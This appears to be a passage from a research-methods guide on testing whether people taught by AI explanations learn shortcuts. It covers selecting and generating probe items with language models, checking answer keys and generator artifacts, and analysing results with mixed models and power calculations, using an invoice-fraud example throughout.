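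More recently, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated the whole cycle in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. They studied how people choose between two products rated by experts of differing reliability. Language models designed experiments for which two theories predicted different results, then revised the theory that did worse. In one run of ten experiments, the models arrived at the theory that a one-point difference in ratings affects people's choices more when both ratings are low than when both are high.

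Jagadish and colleagues then registered their predictions and tested them on new people. Where the new theory and an older one predicted opposite choices, people's choices matched the new theory 26 to 36 percentage points more often, depending on the older theory. But the tendency was much less visible elsewhere. When the researchers raised all the ratings in a choice by the same amount, the share choosing the predicted option fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero. A clerk's shortcut could likewise have a large effect on the chosen invoices and hardly any on most others.

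A search may also fail to settle what people are doing. Cavagnaro and colleagues compared three formulas for how quickly people forget words, using a computer to choose the delay before each memory test. They ran the experiment four times with five people each. Two runs strongly favoured the same formula, with probabilities of 89% and nearly 100%, but the other two were inconclusive, partly because individuals forgot in very different patterns. Clerks may differ just as much, so the researcher should fit a separate model to each clerk when there are enough decisions.

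In *auto-psych* (2026), three independent searches started from the same theories and tested 120 people each. All three found a model that fitted people's responses better than the original theories, though in one search the improvement was only slight. The best models differed between searches but made fairly similar predictions. The fitted model can therefore be good at predicting which invoices clerks will get wrong even if it doesn't explain their mistakes well.

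None of these experiments taught people with AI explanations. They are evidence that the method can find real weaknesses in human decisions, but not that it will find every shortcut an explainer has taught.

### Why clerks may fail on the chosen items

An invoice may be hard for everyone, like the one with the blurred date, so clerks can get it wrong without using a shortcut. To check for this, the researcher can give the chosen invoices to three new groups. One learns from the explanations, one practises on the same invoices without explanations, and one is told the rule directly. The table shows three possible results.

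| Told the rule | With explanations | Without explanations | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 40% | 65% | The explanations taught or strengthened a shortcut |
| 87% | 40% | 41% | The weakness has another source, and the explanations didn't remove it |
| 45% | 40% | 41% | The invoices are hard even for people who know the rule |

In the middle row, the clerks may have learned the shortcut from the practice invoices, or they may have already distrusted urgent wording. Adding a group with no practice would help separate these possibilities.

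Choosing items with the largest predicted difference can also make the test too easy. In *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), an experiment on colour perception, researchers changed the mixture of colours to widen the gap between the accuracy levels that two theories predicted. They stopped short of the widest gap because people would have scored close to the maximum on many of the more extreme mixtures.

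#### Trick items that nobody would meet

A search that can invent invoices may produce absurd ones, such as a calm request for a million pounds for a single stapler. Golan and colleagues had this problem with images. When their search could change every pixel, many of the images on which standard programs disagreed were meaningless to people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched only images that a generator trained on photographs could produce. Some of the results were still odd, but people largely agreed about them. An individual's answer matched the majority answer of the other viewers about 86% of the time.

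The simplest way to get realistic invoices is to search a company's past ones before inventing any. If the researcher needs new ones, experienced clerks who know nothing about the study can judge whether each could plausibly arrive in a normal year, and the researcher should drop any that most clerks reject. Clerks should not reject an invoice just because it is rare, since rare invoices can still be realistic and the researcher can deal with rarity later.

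#### Items with a disputed answer

The search also tends to pick up mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the shortcut fails on 800 of 40,000 invoices, and the company has recorded the wrong verdict for another 400. If the researcher looks for invoices on which clerks are likely to contradict the recorded verdict, both kinds will come up. Invoices with wrongly recorded verdicts make up only 1% of the full pool, but they could make up a third of the list, even though the clerks judged them correctly.

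At least two specialists should therefore judge every chosen invoice independently, without seeing the recorded verdict or the models' predictions. The researcher discards any invoice on which they disagree and corrects the answer key where they agree on a verdict that differs from the recorded one. This has to happen before the new clerks take the test, because afterwards the researcher would be tempted to dispute only inconvenient results. The researcher should also report how many invoices were discarded. If the specialists disagree on half of the invoices, the rule is probably too vague to teach.

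Agreement among the clerks cannot replace this check, because clerks who have all learned the same shortcut will agree and still be wrong. Reznik and colleagues could use agreement between viewers because they wanted to know how people see the images.

#### Items chosen because of noise

Chance errors can spoil a match between two sets of items, and they are a bigger problem when the researcher picks the worst-scoring items from a large pool. Suppose 1,000 invoices are all equally hard, and clerks judge each one correctly 80% of the time. If ten clerks judge each invoice, about 33 invoices will get five or fewer correct verdicts by chance alone. The average score on those 33 is 48%, which looks like a serious weakness. When new clerks judge the same invoices, the average returns to about 80%.

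A fitted model reduces this problem by learning from many invoices at once, but it doesn't remove it, because the highest scores tend to go to invoices where the model's errors are largest. The researcher should fix the list of invoices, then test it on a second sample of clerks and report only the second sample's results. The comparison groups need new clerks too, because otherwise the selection would lower the explanation group's score but not the comparison groups' scores.

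#### Comparing two explainers

Even with new clerks, a list chosen against one explainer does not fairly compare it with another. Reznik and colleagues tested four image-recognition programs on 1,008 images, each chosen because two of the programs disagreed about it. When a program was one of the two that disagreed, its answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. When the disagreement was between two other programs, its answers matched people's 64.6% to 72.0% of the time.

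If the researcher searches only for invoices on which explainer A's shortcuts fail, the clerks taught by explainer B will probably do better on those invoices, even if B teaches equally bad shortcuts. The comparison is fairer if the researcher runs a search of the same size against each explainer, gives all the chosen invoices to both groups of clerks, and reports the results for each list separately.

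### How much a weakness matters in use

If new clerks fail on invoices that pass these checks, and the comparison groups do much better, the explanations have left people with a weakness. A handful of good invoices can be enough to support this claim about what can go wrong. If the search finds none, that is much weaker evidence that there is no weakness, since the pool may contain no suitable invoices or the fitted model may have missed the shortcut.

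The score on the chosen invoices isn't an estimate of accuracy at work, and even ranking explainers by it can mislead. In the experiment by Golan and colleagues with handwritten digits, the two programs that were best overall at predicting people's answers did worse than standard programs on ordinary digits. Likewise, an explainer that scores better on the chosen invoices could do worse on the invoices that arrive on a normal day.

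To estimate the effect at work, the researcher needs to know how common the weak kind of invoice is:

accuracy in use = share of weak kind × accuracy on weak kind + share of the rest × accuracy on the rest

Suppose the weak kind is fraud in calm wording. A random sample of 1,000 recent invoices contains 20 of them, a share of 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 3%. Clerks taught by the explainer score 40% on the calm frauds that the search picked, but those were the most misleading ones available. On calm frauds drawn at random they score 50%, which is the figure to use. If they score 90% on everything else, then

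accuracy in use = 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90% = 89.2%

The weakness lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. If calm frauds made up 20% of invoices, accuracy would be 82%. When nobody can describe in words a weakness that the search finds, the researcher can define the weak kind as invoices above a chosen disagreement score and count them in the random sample.

Overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, however, because a missed fraud usually costs more than a delayed payment. If 4% of all invoices are fraudulent and half of those are calm, clerks who catch 50% of the calm frauds and 90% of the urgent ones catch only 70% of all frauds. The company would pay the other 30%, even though its clerks are right about 89% of invoices.

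The share can also change because people exploit the weakness. Fraudsters who discover that clerks look for urgency can start writing politely, so a company that expects this should give the chosen invoices far more weight than past frequencies suggest. Last year's frequencies are a better guide for the park wardens, because the trees' symptoms don't depend on what the wardens look for.

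## Writing shifted test items with language models

A search can only choose from the items in its pool. If a company's records contain 20 calm frauds and no refund requests, a researcher who wants 40 of each will need new ones, which a language model can write in minutes. It is harder to make sure that each new item changes what the researcher meant to change without changing the correct verdict.

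Exam writers worked on this problem long before language models. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) traces *automatic item generation* to researchers who needed large numbers of good questions for digital tests. They often wrote a template, such as "a + b = ?", and had a program fill in the values. This guarantees the right answer, but the questions all look alike. Language models can also vary the story, wording and format, as a probe set requires, but they can get the answer wrong.

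### The steps

For the invoices, the researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Write down what must stay the same (the rule, the correct verdict and, for calm frauds, the tone) and what must change (the story, the numbers, the kind of payment or the format).
2. Choose the facts that decide the verdict, then ask the model to write an item around them.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the intended verdict work it out from the finished text.
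4. Check that people who know the rule find the new items about as hard as the old ones.
5. Have people review a random sample, or every item if there are only a few dozen.
6. Store the model's name and version, the full prompt and the date with each item.

In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to write banks of physics problems that share a solution but differ in appearance. In one bank, someone pushes or pulls an object over rough ground at an angle. The model could invent a horse with a sledge or a person with a couch, but the angle had to be between 10 and 60 degrees, and a short program calculated the force. The numbers also have to suit the story, since a realistic weight for a couch is too heavy for a backpack. The researchers saved the prompts in the same file as the problems, so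 anyone who finds a faulty problem can look for others from the same prompt.

### How 8,671 maths problems got a variant

Macina and colleagues needed thousands of new problems to test their simulated student after each tutoring session. They began with 10,500 problems from a public collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rewrote each one with new numbers, a new story or both, while keeping the structure of the solution. It then solved each variant in a fresh context, without seeing the intended answer. If its answer differed from the intended one, it wrote another variant, up to three times.

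To check difficulty, the small language model that played the student tried each source problem and its variant 16 times. Macina and colleagues rejected variants that it solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the source's by more than 37.5 percentage points. Almost 99% of the problems ended up with an acceptable variant. They then dropped pairs in which the student never solved one of the problems or solved one more than 90% of the time, which left 8,238 pairs for training and 433 for testing. (The solve rates they report for the final pairs still range from 0% to 100%, so it is unclear how strictly they applied this last filter.)

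#### The blind re-solve

Having the model solve each variant again without seeing its first answer catches one-off errors, but the model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants have a wrong answer. If the model repeats its error on 30 of them, the check removes only 20, and the other 30 look verified.

Such repeats are likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A solver from another developer is therefore a better choice than the generator itself, but it is only partly independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to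 0.3 between human forecasters.

Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, describe an error that automatic verification missed. A question asked for the distance to a point 4 units across and 7 units up, which is √65, or about 8.06. The options were 11, 8, 7 and "none of the above". The system marked "none of the above" as correct because 8 isn't exact, but the two physicists judged 8 to be correct.

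For a rule as definite as the invoice rule, a program can calculate the verdict from the chosen facts, so nobody has to trust a model's reasoning. The researcher still has to check whether the text conveys those facts. They can ask a few people to read each invoice and write down the account's age, the amount and the usual amount, then compare these notes with the program's values.

#### The difficulty check

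On average, the student solved 28.9% of the training sources and 28.0% of their variants. Individual pairs matched less closely, so a source that the student solved in 8 of 16 attempts could have a variant that it solved in only 2. The correlation between the two solve rates was about 0.65, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for the gap within a pair, though some of that is noise from only 16 attempts. These gaps largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but may not over the 20 or 40 items in a test for people.

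The same model took the final test, so matching its solve rates was the right choice. Those rates are weak evidence of how hard people would find the problems.

#### What neither check can detect

A variant can pass both checks even though a shortcut still works on it. In one source problem, *m* is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The equation shows that m² − 2m is 7, so the answer is 8. In the variant, *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. A student who adds the two constant terms in each problem, ignoring their signs, gets both answers right (7 + 1 = 8 and 4 + 10 = 14).

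Changing −4 to +4 in the variant would make the right answer 6, while the shortcut would still give 14. A generator is unlikely to make that change unless the prompt names the shortcut. The researcher should therefore list the known shortcuts in the specification and have a program apply each one to every new item.

The wrong options in multiple-choice items also need checking, because an item can detect a shortcut only if the wrong answer it leads to is among the options. Wu and Ismaili had a system rewrite each of 13 physics questions 19 times. By their own ratings, 95% of the 247 new questions kept the physics of the original, and 89% were solvable as written. Only 59% kept the logic of the wrong options, which often correspond to common misconceptions.

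### One invoice in three new forms

The first item in the table is a calmly worded fraud, so the urgent-wording shortcut fails on it. Suppose an amount counts as unusually high if it is at least three times what the supplier normally charges.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Marlow Cleaning requests £4,800 within 30 days, to an account opened 12 days ago. It usually charges £1,200. |
| New surface | Teal Printing requests £7,500 within 30 days, to an account opened 41 days ago. It usually charges £1,500. |
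| New domain | A customer requests a £640 refund "whenever convenient", to a card she registered last week. Her earlier refunds were about £80. |
| New format | In an email thread of 15 June, Marlow Cleaning requests £4,800 on the usual terms. A bank notice further down dates the account to 3 June, and three older invoices are for £1,200. |

With its new surface, the item keeps the calm tone, the verdict and both warning signs. A program can confirm the signs by checking that 41 days is under the 60-day limit and that £7,500 is five times £1,500. The researcher can check the tone by asking people who don't know the study's purpose whether the request sounds urgent.

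Even a change of story can add a hidden step. In one of the physics problems by Liu, Murch and colleagues, a boat drifts 5 metres through the water before a net stops it over another 2. The water's drag acts over all 7 metres, but the text doesn't say so, and students found the problem one of the hardest in its bank. Another problem didn't make clear where a stunt performer's 15-metre fall onto a mat ended, and students asked about it during the exam. Having people try the problems before the test and note the facts they used would probably reveal both faults.

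The refund request is meant to preserve the link between fraud and an unusually large amount sent to an unfamiliar destination. No program can confirm that this link holds for refunds, so two fraud specialists should judge the request without seeing the intended verdict. The card is only a week old because the clerks never learned whether the 60-day limit applies to cards, so the answer for a 50-day-old card would have been debatable.

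An item written for a new domain may be the old item with different nouns. When Wu and Ismaili asked their system for problems on a new theme, such as astronomy or the life sciences, it mostly replaced objects and cover stories. Only 5% of their questions about abstract objects received a new scenario. A reviewer can check for this by trying to turn the new item back into an invoice with a few word substitutions. If replacing "claim" with "invoice" and "policyholder" with "supplier" is enough, the item counts as a surface change. The refund request needs more than word substitutions, because the clerk has to recognise that a newly registered card plays the same role as a new account.

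The email thread contains every fact in the original, but clerks now have to work out the account's age by finding two dates and subtracting. People who have been told the rule should read the thread and note the age and the usual amount before giving a verdict. If many of them get the age wrong, the item tests careful reading more than the rule.

### When the generator's style gives away the answer

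A model that writes hundreds of frauds may keep using the same phrases for them. Clerks could then learn the phrases during the test, or recognise them from the explanations.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured how strong a language model's writing habits can be. In their task, a reader sees two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write the second sentences, then trained a classifier to predict the answer from the second sentence alone. If those sentences held no clues, the classifier would have been right about a third of the time, but its accuracy was 86% to 96%. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly for contradictions.

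People have such habits too. The same classifier reached 72% on sentences written by people, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) had used this kind of test to expose cues in human-written data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did well on the other models' sentences, so mixing several generators may not remove the cues. The three models are old, though, and newer ones may write more varied text.

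For the invoices, the researcher can blank out the account's age and all the amounts, then train a classifier to predict the verdict from the remaining text. If half of the invoices are fraudulent, accuracy on invoices the classifier hasn't seen should be close to 50%. But in the four unseen kinds of invoice, every calm one is fraudulent and every urgent one is genuine, so the classifier could score 100% from tone alone, which the researcher set on purpose. The same language model should therefore also write the four familiar kinds, and the researcher should run the classifier separately on calm and urgent invoices. If accuracy is still high, the researcher can check which words the classifier relies on to see what to rewrite.

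If clerks do worse on model-written versions of familiar invoices than on the company's real ones, part of any drop on the probe items comes from the rewriting, not the planned shift.

With multiple-choice items, the researcher can hide the question and show only the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) does this with three language models and takes a majority vote. A correct vote doesn't always mean the options contain a crude cue, because the models may have guessed the hidden question from the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models tested this way on a set of science questions had guessed the hidden question 83% of the time when they answered correctly, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly.

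### When the explainer and the generator are related

If one model writes both the explanations and the test items, words and examples it uses often can appear in both. People who read that model's explanations would then find the items more familiar than people who read another model's explanations.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in tests that models take. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examines whether a test set written by a model inflates that model's score, and *Silencer* (2025) traces this bias to several causes, including a preference for familiar content. Review by a model can add to the problem. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to text from their own model families. None of this work involved people learning from explanations, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

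The researcher can measure it by having two unrelated models each write half of the items. Suppose explainers A and B are built on those two models.

| | Items by model A | Items by model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who read explainer A | 78% | 71% | 74.5% |
| Clerks who read explainer B | 72% | 75% | 73.5% |

family advantage = (78 − 71) − (72 − 75) = 10 points

Explainer A would appear to be 6 points better with only model A's items, but the explainers are nearly equal with both sets. If only one explainer is being tested, it is simpler to have a model from another developer write the items and to add some that people wrote.

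### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

To compare simulated with real difficulty, Liu, Murch and colleagues used 20 of their problem banks in exams for more than 220 students and had 17 language models answer the problems in 13 of those banks. Within a bank, the correlation between the share of models and the share of students that solved each variant ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. The models' answers correctly identified two of the three banks whose variants differed in difficulty for students, but wrongly identified two others.

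Students found the variants about equally hard in 15 of the 20 banks, according to a statistical test. But only 5 to 20 students answered each variant included in that analysis. With ten answers each, two variants could differ by 20 points without the test detecting it.

More capable models don't solve the problem and may make it worse. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate how hard reading and writing questions were. As described earlier, telling a model to answer like a weak student hardly helps. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) also reports that simulated examinees vary too little, which makes difficulty estimates especially unreliable for easy items.

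*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) recommends screening items cheaply with models, then running small pilots with people. The rule group described earlier can judge the rewritten invoices alongside the originals.

### How model-written items compare with human-written ones

Several studies have tested both kinds of question on real students. They usually report difficulty and *discrimination*, which is how well a question separates strong students from weak ones.

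The largest of them is by Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*. In 71 college classes, students answered questions that OpenAI's o3-mini had written for their course. In 20 statistics classes, they answered questions from a standardized exam. Isley and colleagues described each question with a standard formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − *b*)))

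Here *a* is the discrimination, *b* is the difficulty, and an average student has an ability of 0. The model-written questions averaged *a* = 1.3 and *b* = −0.45, and the exam questions averaged *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.35. An average student would answer a question with the model-written averages correctly 64% of the time, and one with the exam averages 40% of the time. The difference in discrimination could easily be due to chance. The classes weren't randomly assigned and mostly studied different subjects, but the large difference in difficulty is still surprising, because Isley and colleagues had kept only the ten model-written questions that a model judged hardest out of every 20 or more.

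Medical schools have compared model-written and human-written questions more directly, by giving both to the same students. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, used questions from the free version of Microsoft Copilot with almost no editing. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, had experts screen and correct the model's questions first. The table adds results from *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* and from *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, which compared only 15 model-written questions with 14 by teachers.

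| Study | Correct answers, model-written | Correct answers, human-written | Discrimination, model-written | Discrimination, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 66% | 59% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Linde and colleagues | 67% | 65% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| *Quality assurance and validity* | 70% | 64% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* | 79% | 81% | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Only the difference in discrimination found by Knight and colleagues was statistically significant. Three of their 25 model-written questions had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker students did better on them than stronger ones. Expert screening may explain why Linde and colleagues found no such difference, but they also used a newer model and a different subject. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a meta-analysis, was inconclusive. It could combine only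 two studies comparing ChatGPT 3.5 with human writers, and its interval for the difference in discrimination ran from −0.34 to 0.20.

The model-written questions were easier in most of these comparisons, and significantly so in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*. If people write the ordinary held-out items and a model writes the probe items, a probe set that is 7 points easier could hide a 7-point loss of accuracy caused by the shift.

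A question that discriminates well in an exam may also be a poor probe. Discrimination measures whether people who do well on the rest of the test also do well on that question. If the rest of the test is ordinary invoices, clerks who rely on urgent wording can be among the top scorers, and an excellent probe item could have a discrimination of zero. The gap between the rule group and the shortcut group is a better measure of how well an item works as a probe.

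Reviewers also need precise questions. When four experts in the study by Linde and colleagues rated the study's questions, their agreement was only 0.18 on how appropriate the questions were and 0.07 on how instructive they were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wu and Ismaili used yes-or-no questions, such as whether the problem was solvable as written, and discussed every disagreement. Even if reviewers find no faults in 100 randomly chosen items, up to about 3% of the pool could still be faulty, or about 260 items in a pool of 8,671.

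### When to use people's items or real ones

Some decisions need items that a model cannot write. Readers of the Reddit posts had to tell whether a person or a model wrote each one, so the human-written posts had to come from people. When people predict whether a defendant will reoffend, the correct answer comes from the defendant's record. If a model changes the defendant's age and history, the item no longer describes a real person whose later behaviour could show which prediction was right.

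Real items are also better when experts recognise the correct answer but can't state the rule precisely. The generator's prompt would then contain only a rough version of the rule, and the generated items would test that version.

For a small probe set, a language model may not save enough time to justify the extra checks. Knight and colleagues note that an inexperienced writer can need more than 90 minutes to write one good question, so 40 items could take 60 hours. But a clerk who has seen hundreds of frauds would probably need much less time, and properly reviewing 40 model-written invoices takes time too.

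Claims about everyday work should be based on real items when there are enough of them. Model-written items are more useful for finding out why people fail, because real refund requests usually differ from invoices in several ways at once. If clerks score 80% on the model's refund requests and 60% on real ones, the company should expect a score closer to 60% in everyday work, and the researcher should look for what the real requests contain that the model left out.

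## Running the comparison and reading the numbers

Once the test invoices are ready, the researcher needs people to judge them and a plan for comparing the scores. Suppose clerks who read the explanations are right on 78% of ordinary invoices and 57% of refund requests. The researcher can't tell from these scores alone whether the clerks learned almost nothing that carries over to refunds, or learned a great deal but were given hard refund requests.

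### The experiment in order

The researcher first writes a plan and deposits a dated copy with a registry, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. The plan lists the taught rule, the suspected shortcuts and the probe sets, with the correct verdict for every item and the verdict each shortcut would give. It also gives the main comparison, the number of clerks and the reasons for excluding anyone.

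A random draw then puts each clerk into one of four groups. No clerk can be in more than one, because a clerk who has learned the rule can't unlearn it.

| Group | Before deciding on a taught invoice | After deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The explainer's verdict and its reasons | Nothing |
| Verdict only | The explainer's verdict | Nothing |
| Practice with feedback | Nothing | The correct verdict |
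| No help | Nothing | Nothing |

The choice of comparison group depends on the claim being tested. Subtracting the verdict-only group's score from the explanation group's score shows how much the reasons added. Subtracting the practice group's score shows whether explanations taught more than right answers would have. Subtracting the no-help group's score gives the total benefit of the explainer.

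In the teaching phase, all four groups judge the same 40 invoices, while a program records their verdicts and how long they take. If the explanation group spends twice as long on each invoice, some of its advantage may come from closer reading.

For the unaided test, the researcher takes away the explainer and any notes. Each clerk judges 20 ordinary held-out invoices, 20 near probes (invoices on which urgent wording is no longer associated with fraud) and 20 far probes (refund requests). Clerks also judge ten of the taught invoices again, to measure how much they remember. Half of the items in each set are fraudulent, and clerks get no feedback.

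The items come in random order, because clerks who always judged the refund requests last would be most tired when they did so. But seeing a refund request between two invoices may hint that the same rule applies to both kinds of item. To test whether clerks notice this by themselves, a separate group should judge only refund requests.

The researcher should also report how many people in each group left before the test. The volunteers in Shu and colleagues' study were unpaid and could stop whenever they liked, and on average they stopped after about 11 texts. That works when the researcher can use each decision as soon as someone makes it, but most of these volunteers would never reach a test that follows 40 taught items. If struggling clerks leave one group more often than another, the clerks who remain in each group are no longer comparable.

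A delayed test is necessary only if someone claims that the benefit lasts. It needs new items, all the original groups, and clerks who didn't take the first test. The researcher can split the items in half and use each half as the early test for some clerks and the late test for others. Otherwise, an easier late test could hide forgetting.

### Why a fall in accuracy misleads

Suppose the unaided test gives the results below, with the verdict-only group as the control.

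| Items | Control | Explanation | Explanation effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 60% | 78% | 18 points | |
| Near probes | 58% | 71% | 13 points | 72% |
| Far probes | 55% | 57% | 2 points | 11% |

The *retained share* is the part of the explanation effect that survives the shift:

retained share = explanation effect on probe items ÷ explanation effect on ordinary held-out items

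For the near probes, that is 13 ÷ 18, or 72%.

The explanation group's accuracy fell by 21 points from ordinary to far items. The control group, which never read the explanations, also became less accurate, falling from 60% to 55%. Those 5 points are the best available estimate of how much harder the far items are. The other 16 points are the drop in the explanation effect, from 18 points on ordinary items to 2 on far items. On the near probes, the explanation group's accuracy fell by 7 points, 2 from added difficulty and 5 from a smaller explanation effect.

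Suppose the explanation group had the same scores, but the control group scored 42% on the far items. Untaught people can do worse than chance if a cue they already trust is misleading. The explanation effect on far items would then be 57 − 42 = 15 points, and the retained share would be 83%. The explanation group's score would still fall by 21 points from near to far items, but 18 of those points would come from the far items being harder and only 3 from a smaller explanation effect.

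The retained share is misleading when the effect on ordinary items is small. An effect of 3 points on ordinary items and 2 on probes gives a retained share of 67%, but both true effects could easily be zero. The researcher should always report the effects themselves, and report the share only when the effect on ordinary items is clearly positive.

Control group scores this close to guessing can also understate difficulty, so the scores of clerks who were told the rule directly are a useful second check.

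### Treating the invoices as a sample

Researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for clerks and invoices beyond those in the study. A common analysis computes each clerk's average score and compares the groups with a standard test. This accounts for differences between clerks but treats the invoices in the study as if no others existed. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that this produces far too many false positives, and think it explains many failures to replicate findings in psychology.

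A *mixed model* handles both sources of variation. It estimates the average effects while allowing individual people and individual items to differ from the average. For a correct or incorrect verdict, the averages follow

log-odds of a correct verdict = *a* + *b* × explained + *c* × probe + *d* × explained × probe

where "explained" is 1 for clerks who had explanations and 0 for the others, and "probe" is 1 for probe items and 0 for ordinary ones. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Leaving out the individual differences, the ordinary and far results above give *a* = 0.41, *b* = 0.86, *c* = −0.20 and *d* = −0.78. The last number is the *interaction* between group and item type. It measures how much of the explanation effect disappears on the probe items, so it is the number the researcher tests.

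In R, a free statistics program, the whole model takes one line:

`correct ~ group * type + (type | person) + (group | item)`

The first bracket gives each clerk an individual level of ability and an individual drop on probe items. The second gives each invoice its own difficulty and its own explanation effect. Leaving out these individual drops and effects can produce many more false positives. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with two groups of people, two conditions that everyone went through, and no real interaction. A correct analysis should detect an interaction in about 5% of such experiments. A model that let people differ in ability but not in the size of their drop between conditions detected one in 17% of experiments with four observations per condition and 40% with 16. Adding the missing term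 lowered the rate to about 6%.

In the trial of hints for Reddit posts, Shu and colleagues used a model that gives each person and each text its own accuracy level, but doesn't allow the difference between human-written and AI-written texts to vary from person to person. People surely differ in how readily they answer "AI-written", which raises their accuracy on AI-written texts and lowers it on human-written ones. Two of the tests for whether the trained explainer's advantage was larger on AI-written texts gave p-values of 0.033 and 0.028, which are probably too small because the model leaves out this variation. The overall advantage of 8.6 points is much less affected, because a tendency to give one answer largely cancels out over both kinds of text.

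The model measures effects in log-odds and the retained share uses percentage points, so they can lead to different conclusions. Raising accuracy from 60% to 78% is a change of 0.86 in log-odds, and so is raising it from 85% to about 93%. If the control group scored 85% on some easy probe items, an effect of the same strength would appear as 8 points instead of 18. The retained share would be 44%, although the model would show no interaction. Reporting both makes it easier to see when a loss occurs because the control group's accuracy was already high.

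### How many people

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a loss of 5 points in the explanation effect, as on the near probes. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, a simple formula gives

people per group = 2 × 7.85 × variance of one person's measured drop ÷ 0.05²

The drop is a clerk's accuracy on ordinary items minus her accuracy on probe items. It varies partly by chance, because she judges only 20 items of each type. With accuracy near 65%, chance contributes a variance of 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20 = 0.0228. Clerks also differ in their true drops. If the variance of those true drops is 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points), the total variance is 0.0328, and the formula gives about 206 people per group, or 824 for all four groups.

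The 0.01 describes how much people's drops differ, not how much their overall ability differs. A generally able clerk does well on both types of item, so her ability cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other.

Detecting larger losses takes far fewer people. Under the same assumptions, 52 people per group would be enough to detect a loss of 10 points, and 21 would be enough for the 16 points lost on the far probes. Giving each clerk 40 items of each type instead of 20 would reduce the 206 people needed per group to 135.

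Taking the expected effect from an earlier study is risky if that effect is standardized, meaning divided by the spread of people's average scores. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people recognised a word about 16 milliseconds faster when the letters flashed just before it closely resembled its spelling. The standardized effect was 0.19 when they averaged over 20 words per person and 0.87 when they used all 420, because averaging over more words removes noise. For reaction times, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people and 40 words. The invoice test needs 206 × 20 = 4,120 verdicts for each item type in each group, so 1,600 would be far too few.

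### Why few items limit the claim

The figure of 206 assumes that the explanations help equally on every invoice of a given type. They may help a lot with an obviously inflated bill and hardly at all with a borderline one. Suppose the effect varies between invoices of the same type with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average effect over 20 invoices then depends on which 20 the researcher happened to choose. For the difference between ordinary and probe items, the resulting standard error is

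√(2 × 0.10² ÷ 20) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

Testing more people doesn't reduce this error. With 206 people per group, the chance of detecting a 5-point loss is about 28% instead of 80%. With unlimited people it would still be only about 35%. *Power contours* (2019) makes the general point that the number of items and the variation between them limit the chance of detecting an effect, however many participants are tested.

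In real experiments, adding people may not make up for having too few items. According to *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), one online experiment on how people produce words would reach 80% power with 90 items and about 80 people. With 20 or 40 items, power would stay well below 80% even with 96 people.

The remedy is to use a larger pool of items, only some of which each clerk needs to judge. If the researcher prepares 200 invoices of each type and gives every clerk a random 20 of each, about 300 clerks per group are enough to detect the 5-point loss. Shu and colleagues distributed the texts in their trial among participants in much the same way.

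A standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, but effects vary this much in some fields. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 trials of antidepressants that measured depression with 17 questions. The standard deviation of the effect across questions was nearly as large as the average effect. Much of this variation arose because the drugs had a larger effect on six of the questions than on the rest. In their simulations, ignoring such variation made standard errors up to 50% too small.

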